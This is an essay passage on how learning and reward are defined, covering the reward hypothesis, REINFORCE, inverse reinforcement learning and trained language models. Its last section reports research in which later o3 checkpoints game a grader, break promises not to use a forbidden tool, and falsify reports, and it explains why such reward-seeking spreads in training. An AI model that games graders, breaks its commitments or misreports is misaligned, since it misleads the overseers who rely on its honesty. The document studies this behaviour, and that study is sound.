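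This network learns unless learning is defined as a change in the weights. Lövdén and colleagues mention changes in connection weights as an example of a purely structural definition, and warn that such definitions may be too narrow to use across disciplines. Similarly, an engineer could store the counts in the Bayes-adaptive table as activations, as numbers in a file, or as weights that a fixed rule increases by 1, and every pull would be the same.

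The difference between weights and activations can still matter. *Latent learning* suggests that what a system learns slowly, through changes in its parameters, may stay closer to the task or format in which it was learned, while episodic memory, meaning stored records of particular experiences, may allow more flexible use of the same material. The paper compares this to a theory of the brain in which the hippocampus learns quickly and remembers episodes, while the neocortex learns more slowly and generally. Experiments can test whether the two kinds of storage differ in this way, and the result doesn't depend on which kind we call "learning".

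Frozen weights also limit what a system can learn. The one-unit network can learn which lever is better, but it can't learn to do this faster. Suppose the levers swap roles after a hundred pulls. By then m is about 60, so the network will keep pulling the wrong lever for roughly another hundred pulls. It will be just as slow in every other box where this happens, because it can't change how it updates m. Further training could make it faster, for example by lowering the first weight from 1 to 0.9 so that old results gradually lose their influence.

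### Facts and levels of description

Johansson distinguishes three levels for describing the same experiment. In his example, a thirsty rat gets water from an experimenter if it turns around while techno music is playing or presses a lever while classical music is playing. The descriptive level covers only this arrangement. At the functional level, one asks whether the arrangement changed the rat's behaviour, and at the cognitive level, what mechanism produced the change. Johansson defines learning at the functional level, so that researchers can agree that a rat has learned while disagreeing about how.

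Johansson applies this to a reasoning program called OpenNARS for Applications. In the simplest of three tasks, the program had to choose one of two stimuli using feedback, and it chose correctly 100 per cent of the time. In another, he reversed the conditions midway and the program adjusted its choices. He needed only the program's responses and the feedback to conclude that it had learned, but he explains how it learned by describing its rules of inference and the hypotheses it forms with them.

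Much of the dispute about fixed functions and frozen weights is about these levels rather than facts. One person can say that the one-unit network has stopped learning because its weights are frozen, and another that it is still learning because its rewards are rising, while both agree about every weight, activation and pull. The line between behaviour and mechanism also depends on what counts as behaviour. Johansson, following De Houwer, counts neural processes and cognitive events as behaviour if they are observable in principle. On that reading, an unfed rat learning a maze already changes its behaviour when its brain starts to respond to the maze differently.

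The facts matter more for the rats. On the tenth day nobody could tell from their runs whether they knew the way, and feeding them tested this. If the late-fed group had needed six more runs to get from 16 wrong turns to 5, as the always-fed group did, there would have been no reason to think they already knew the way.

The definitions still conflict in some cases where all the facts are known. For example, the discussion of AIXI included an agent that updates its beliefs about the box correctly but tosses a coin to choose each lever.

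| Case | Behaviour changed by regularities (De Houwer) | Properties updated by information (Barron) | Both combined (Lövdén) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen scale | No | Yes, unless "structured" excludes it | No |
| Vending machine after one coin | Once a second coin shows the change | Yes | Yes |
| Late-fed rat after ten runs | Only the improvement so far | Yes | Yes |
| Network with frozen weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
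| Agent that updates beliefs but tosses a coin | No, unless updating counts as behaviour | Yes | No |

The believing coin-tosser differs from the rat because no future reward would reveal what it has stored. Its potential, as defined above, is the same as that of an agent with no beliefs, so anyone who can see only its pulls has no reason to call it a learner. A programmer who can read its code might well disagree, because changing one line so that the program consults its beliefs before each pull would make it choose the better lever at once. The same change wouldn't help a plain coin-tosser, which has no beliefs to consult.

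## What makes a signal a reward

A programmer who wants the believing coin-tosser to use its beliefs has to specify which lever counts as better. So far the better lever has been the one that pays out more often, because the payouts were the rewards. But a box might also click or flash a light after each pull, and something has to make the payout a reward and the click or light just an observation.

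A reward can be defined as a score that expresses what somebody wants, as whatever number the learning rule uses to strengthen actions, or as the quantity that best explains what the agent does. In the two-lever box, the payouts usually fit all three definitions, but changing one sign in a program is enough to make the definitions apply to different quantities.

### A score that expresses what somebody wants

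For Sutton and Barto, the reward is part of the task, so a designer can fix it before any agent exists. This works only if a number at each step can express what the designer wants. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out exactly which goals the hypothesis is true of. They assume no rewards at the start, only preferences between histories of observations and actions, and between lotteries over such histories. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, the histories it produces are always preferable. The preferences can belong to the agent or to a designer who watches it.

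The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a 50 per cent chance of A is at least as good as a 50 per cent chance of B when the other half of the lottery is the same. The same goes for any other chance.
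- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If preferences meet these conditions, every history h can be assigned a utility u(h) so that the preferred of two lotteries is the one with the higher average utility. The change in utility that each new event brings is already a kind of reward. But that change may depend on everything that happened before, so calculating it may require remembering the entire history.

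Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to get a reward that depends only on the latest event. The axiom concerns how much better one history is than another, which can be defined from preferences alone. History A is better than B by as much as C is better than D if a fair coin toss between A and D is as good as one between B and C. The axiom requires that putting the same event t in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t.

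They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ for which

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where the empty history has a utility of 0. This is the return again, except that the discount can vary from event to event. The preferences determine the discount, and they determine the rewards up to a change of scale.

A very ordinary wish violates the fifth axiom. Take the payouts out of the box, so that a history is just a series of pulls, and imagine someone who wants the agent to use both levers in two pulls, in either order. If left-then-right is better than left-then-left, then

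r(left) + γ(left) r(right) > r(left) + γ(left) r(left),

so right must have the higher reward. But right-then-left is also better than right-then-right, so by the same reasoning left must have the higher reward. No pair of numbers can do both.

This case resembles one that Bowling and colleagues take from earlier work, and it is easy to fix. If each observation includes the previous pull, the designer can give a reward of 1 for any pull that differs from it. So whether a reward can express this wish depends on what the designer counts as part of an event.

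Goals with a strict limit can violate independence, and extra memory doesn't help when they do. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service whose average safety score is not below zero. Plan A scores 5 for speed and 0 for safety, plan B scores 10 and −1, and plan C scores 0 and 1. The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But an even chance of B or C averages 5 for speed and 0 for safety, while an even chance of A or C averages 2.5 and 0.5. Both lotteries meet the limit, so the company prefers the faster one, between B and C. This reversal violates independence, which is required even for a reward that depends on the whole history.

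Abel and colleagues conclude that reward can't encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. For example, a judge who can't rank justice against mercy, and isn't indifferent between them, has incomplete preferences, which a reward can't express.

Reward also cannot express a preference about what an agent would do in situations that never arise. A museum may want a guard who would refuse a bribe, even if nobody ever offers one. If nobody does, an honest guard and a corrupt one produce the same histories, so the theory has to rank them equally. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats this rule, that policies are ranked only by the histories they produce, as part of the meaning of reward, separate from the axioms of rational preference. The restriction matters because people often care about what an agent would do in circumstances they hope to avoid.

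Defining reward as a score is not circular, because the preferences come first and don't refer to learning or reinforcement. But the definition requires somebody's preferences. A pigeon has no designer to supply them, and if we can infer the pigeon's own preferences only from its behaviour, we are trying to explain that behaviour and no longer using this definition.

### A number that strengthens actions

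A learning program's code contains a number that determines how far each experience changes the policy. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that people should understand reward by this effect on the agent and not assume that it is what the trained agent wants. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods that have no model of the environment and adjust the policy directly, without first estimating what will follow each action.

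One of the simplest is REINFORCE. In the two-lever box, let the agent have one adjustable number, θ, and pull right with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). When θ is 0, p is 0.5, and raising θ raises p. After taking action A and receiving reward R, the agent updates θ by

θ ← θ + αR × g(A).

Here g(A) is the slope of ln π(A) as θ changes, where π(A) is the probability the policy gave to A. The slope is 1 − p for a right pull and −p for a left pull. With a step size α of 1 and θ starting at 0, a right pull that pays raises θ to 0.5 and p to 0.62. If the plus sign in the update is replaced with a minus, the same pull lowers both θ and p.

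| First pull | Chance of this result | p afterwards | p afterwards with the sign flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, paid | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Right, did not pay | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left, paid | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Left, did not pay | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Under the original rule, the average change in θ is 0.6p(1 − p), which is 0.15 on the first pull. This is also the slope of the expected reward, 0.2 + 0.6p, with respect to θ, so on average the rule moves θ in the direction that raises expected reward. The flipped rule moves θ in the direction that lowers it. The box still pays 1, but each payout now makes the agent less likely to pull the same lever again, and the agent drifts towards the worse lever.

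The flipped program is bad at getting reward if reward is a score that the designer chose, because the payout is still the reward. But if reward is whatever strengthens actions, the reward is the negative of the payout, and the program is a good learner. The code fits both descriptions, since subtracting αR is the same as adding α(−R). An engineer who wanted to minimise R could write this program on purpose.

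Defining reward by what it strengthens has the same form as Skinner's definition of a reinforcer. But Skinner had to watch behaviour to find out what strengthened it, whereas anyone can read the sign in this program before the first pull and predict which way a payout will move θ. The code therefore provides the independent evidence that Meehl wanted to get from earlier experiments. Nobody has such code for a pigeon, so the objection that the evidence is circular applies again unless something else, such as brain recordings, reveals the learning rule.

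Even with the code, it's not obvious what "strengthens" means. Many programs subtract a baseline b from the reward and use R − b in the update. If b is 2, which is more than the box ever pays, a right pull changes θ by −0.5 when it pays and by −1 when it doesn't. A left pull changes θ by +0.5 when it pays and by +1 when it doesn't. Every payout weakens the pull before it, yet the average change in θ is still 0.15 in favour of the right lever, because pulls that fail to pay are weakened more. An experimenter who looked only at what followed each payout would take the payouts for punishments, because they are reinforcers only in comparison with getting nothing.

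Comparison is also built into much of the training of language models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the effect of a method called GRPO, in which a model makes several attempts at the same task and each attempt changes the model according to its advantage, meaning how its score compares with the others. If all the attempts score 1, that 1 strengthens nothing. The report gives a simple formula for how training strengthens a behaviour:

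gain per batch = k × f × Ā,

where f is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage, and k is a constant that depends on the training method. When f is zero the gain is zero, so a behaviour that the model never tries gets no reinforcement, however much it would have earned.

Turner strongly doubts that policy-gradient training will generally produce reward optimizers, which the essay defines as agents that reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward and no pizza than the pizza and no reward. The small REINFORCE agent isn't a reward optimizer. Its update rule moves θ towards higher reward, but the resulting policy only repeats the choices that training reinforced. If someone freezes θ at 5 and then swaps the levers, the agent keeps pulling the right lever more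 than 99 per cent of the time, although the right lever now gives less reward.

The post *when is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. AIXI is a clear case, since it would give up the pizza. The objection limits Turner's claim more than it refutes it, since the essay covers only one family of algorithms. But even in that family, training could produce a network that represents its reward and plans how to get it, if such planning earned more reward than habits do. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

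This answer also depends on which changes count as learning. In the network with one memory unit, payouts changed an activation but no weights. The payouts stop being rewards when training ends if only weight updates count, but they remain rewards as long as the network is in use if changes in memory count too.

### The best explanation of what an agent does

Sometimes an observer has no designer to ask and no code to read, and must infer the reward from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised this task in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual problem of finding an optimal policy for given rewards. It starts with a policy, assumed to be optimal, and looks for the rewards. One use is to find out what reward an animal or other natural system is optimising.

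Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives Ng and Russell's test from the Bellman equation. The test applies when the reward depends only on the state. Every action in a state then brings the same immediate reward, so the actions differ only in where they lead. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every state s and action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) v(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over all s′,

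where v is the value of a state under π. In other words, no other action may lead to better states on average. If the reward is zero everywhere, every value is zero, and the condition says only that 0 ≥ 0. Zero reward therefore makes every policy optimal. The computer scientist Mario Martin points out in a lecture that giving every state the same reward also explains any policy.

The two-lever box has only one state, so the reward can depend only on which lever is pulled. "Always right" is optimal whenever the reward for right is at least as large as the reward for left. The true values of 0.8 and 0.2 meet this condition, but so do 1,000 and −3, or 0 and 0. Choosing by coin toss is optimal only if both levers have the same reward.

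One way to choose among these rewards is to pick the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. For an agent that always pulls right, this excludes a reward of zero for both actions. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the simplest version of this method assigns 1 to right and −1 to left. This recovers the agent's preference but not the size of the difference, and it still assumes that the agent is optimal.

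Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption because people make systematic mistakes. They explain a policy using a reward function and a planner, which is any function that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and errors. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.

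For a pigeon that always pulls right, at least these explanations fit:

| Reward for right | Reward for left | How the pigeon plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | It picks the action with the highest reward |
| −1 | 0 | It picks the action with the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | It pulls right whatever the rewards are |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the pigeon's complete policy, so more observation does not help. Some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling every reward changes no preference, and an observer can resolve many other ambiguities by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. This may fail if the agent might be irrational.

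Preferring the simplest explanation is unlikely to single out a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the same measure that gives AIXI its prior. An explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the odd explanations in the table contain very little more than that. A sensible account of a person's goals and biases is likely to be longer. Any sensible account also has a counterpart of nearly the same length that reverses both the goals and the planning. For example, we can describe the flipped REINFORCE program as seeking the negative of the payouts or as seeking the payouts in exactly the wrong way.

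Like AIXI's prior, this measure depends on the choice of programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest program, but doing so requires already knowing which account is sensible.

This uncertainty matters to anyone who wants to act on the pigeon's behalf. Suppose a helper gets one pull, and the value of each lever to the pigeon may be anything from −1 to 1. If the helper pulls the right lever, the pigeon could lose 2 compared with the best choice. Choosing the lever by coin toss reduces the largest expected loss to 1, and no other method does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, without any knowledge of the reward, every policy risks at least half of the greatest possible loss.

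Inferring a reward from a pigeon's pulls and then using it to explain those pulls is circular in the way Postman complained of, because the pulls are the only evidence for the reward. If the pigeon had pulled left, we would have used the same method to infer a reward for pulling left.

A test in a new situation avoids this circularity. The observer can write down the inferred reward, move the grain to the left lever, and predict that a pigeon that values grain will switch levers, while one that only likes the right lever will not. The new pulls are independent evidence because the observer didn't use them to infer the reward.

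But such a test cannot distinguish a pigeon that loves grain and plans well from one that hates grain and always chooses the actions that serve its preferences worst, since both would behave the same way in every box. Telling them apart requires either evidence about the planner, from code or a brain, or what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, such as that animals are not usually wrong about everything. Someone who wants to help the pigeon needs to know whether it likes grain, even though this isn't needed to predict its behaviour.

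### Do trained systems pursue reward?

Language models also provide evidence, because researchers can change what a model believes about its rewards. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, for instance by running tests on its code. A model that tries to do what its users want and one that tries to get a high score from the grader behave alike whenever the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tells them apart by training copies of the same model on invented documents about who prefers what.

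One copy reads that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The other reads the reverse. The documents include memos, news articles and academic papers, about 9,200 for each copy, and they describe only what each party likes, never how an AI behaves, so that the model cannot simply imitate an example. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the measure is

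(rate of double quotes if the grader likes them and users don't) − (rate if users like them and the grader doesn't).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents need to describe both parties because, in early trials with documents about only one, models often inferred that everyone else shared that party's preference, so it was unclear whom they were trying to please.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it made one mistake, rating the version trained to please users as leaning slightly towards the grader. They think this version had learned its role least well.

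They then tested four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) of OpenAI's model o3, all from one long run of reinforcement learning without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the later checkpoints favored the grader more than the earliest did, whether the rival was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. When the documents set two of these rivals against each other, the gaps changed much less.

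Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a task that it could finish only with that tool. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the opposite.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points |
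|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

A test in which the model could falsify official reports showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also looked at models that outside researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points for the ordinary version and only 15 for the cheating one.

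In the late o3 checkpoint, the three meanings of reward refer to different things. The documents describe what OpenAI's leadership wants. The scores that shaped the model's weights came from real graders during training. The model broke its promises because of a false belief about a grader. Its developers were also in the same position as the museum with its guard. They would want a model that keeps its promise even when it believes a grader would reward it for lying, and they could not have learned whether they had one from tasks where honesty and high scores went together.

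The results count against reading Turner as having shown that this sort of training never produces reward-seekers. But they support the narrower point that reward-seeking does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, because the early checkpoint from the same run was much less sensitive to the grader. Højmark and colleagues also measure something broader than Turner's reward optimizer, since a model would score highly whether it pleased the grader as an end in itself or to avoid being changed.

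The experiment also doesn't fully answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. A model that hated the grader's approval and always failed to avoid it would produce the same results. That seems far-fetched, especially given the models' written reasoning. In one transcript, the model considers admitting that it can't finish the task, works out that the grader would fail it for doing so, and decides to break its promise. Højmark and colleagues say they picked such transcripts by hand, so the transcripts illustrate the behaviour but don't show how common it is.

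Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines why reward-seeking would spread during training. In it, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a model's trait more or less common, and check it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as trying to please the grader.

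The formula from *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a rough idea of why. Suppose a model trains equally often on N kinds of task. Each kind has its own useful habit, which appears in 10 per cent of attempts at that kind and doesn't help elsewhere. Reasoning about the grader appears in only 0.1 per cent of attempts, but it helps with every kind and gives the same advantage as the habits. Each habit therefore appears in 0.1/N of all attempts, and the reasoning in 0.001. At first, a habit gains faster if there are fewer than 100 kinds of task, and the reasoning gains faster if there are more. If the reasoning starts out ten times rarer, the threshold is 1,000 kinds. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a toy model, where enough variety in training can make up for a low starting probability of reward-seeking.

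The same report found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helps to predict its frequency afterwards, but that the frequency can change dramatically in between. Predictions improved when they also used the behaviour's advantage under the reward. This resembles Borgstede and Eggert's account of animal learning, but these predictions can fail, because they use only measurements taken before training.

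So far, the evidence that training increases reward-seeking comes from few models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes a course project that tried to repeat the experiment of Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. A single failed replication on a different model can't show whether the difference came from the variety of the training, the amount of it, or something about o3.
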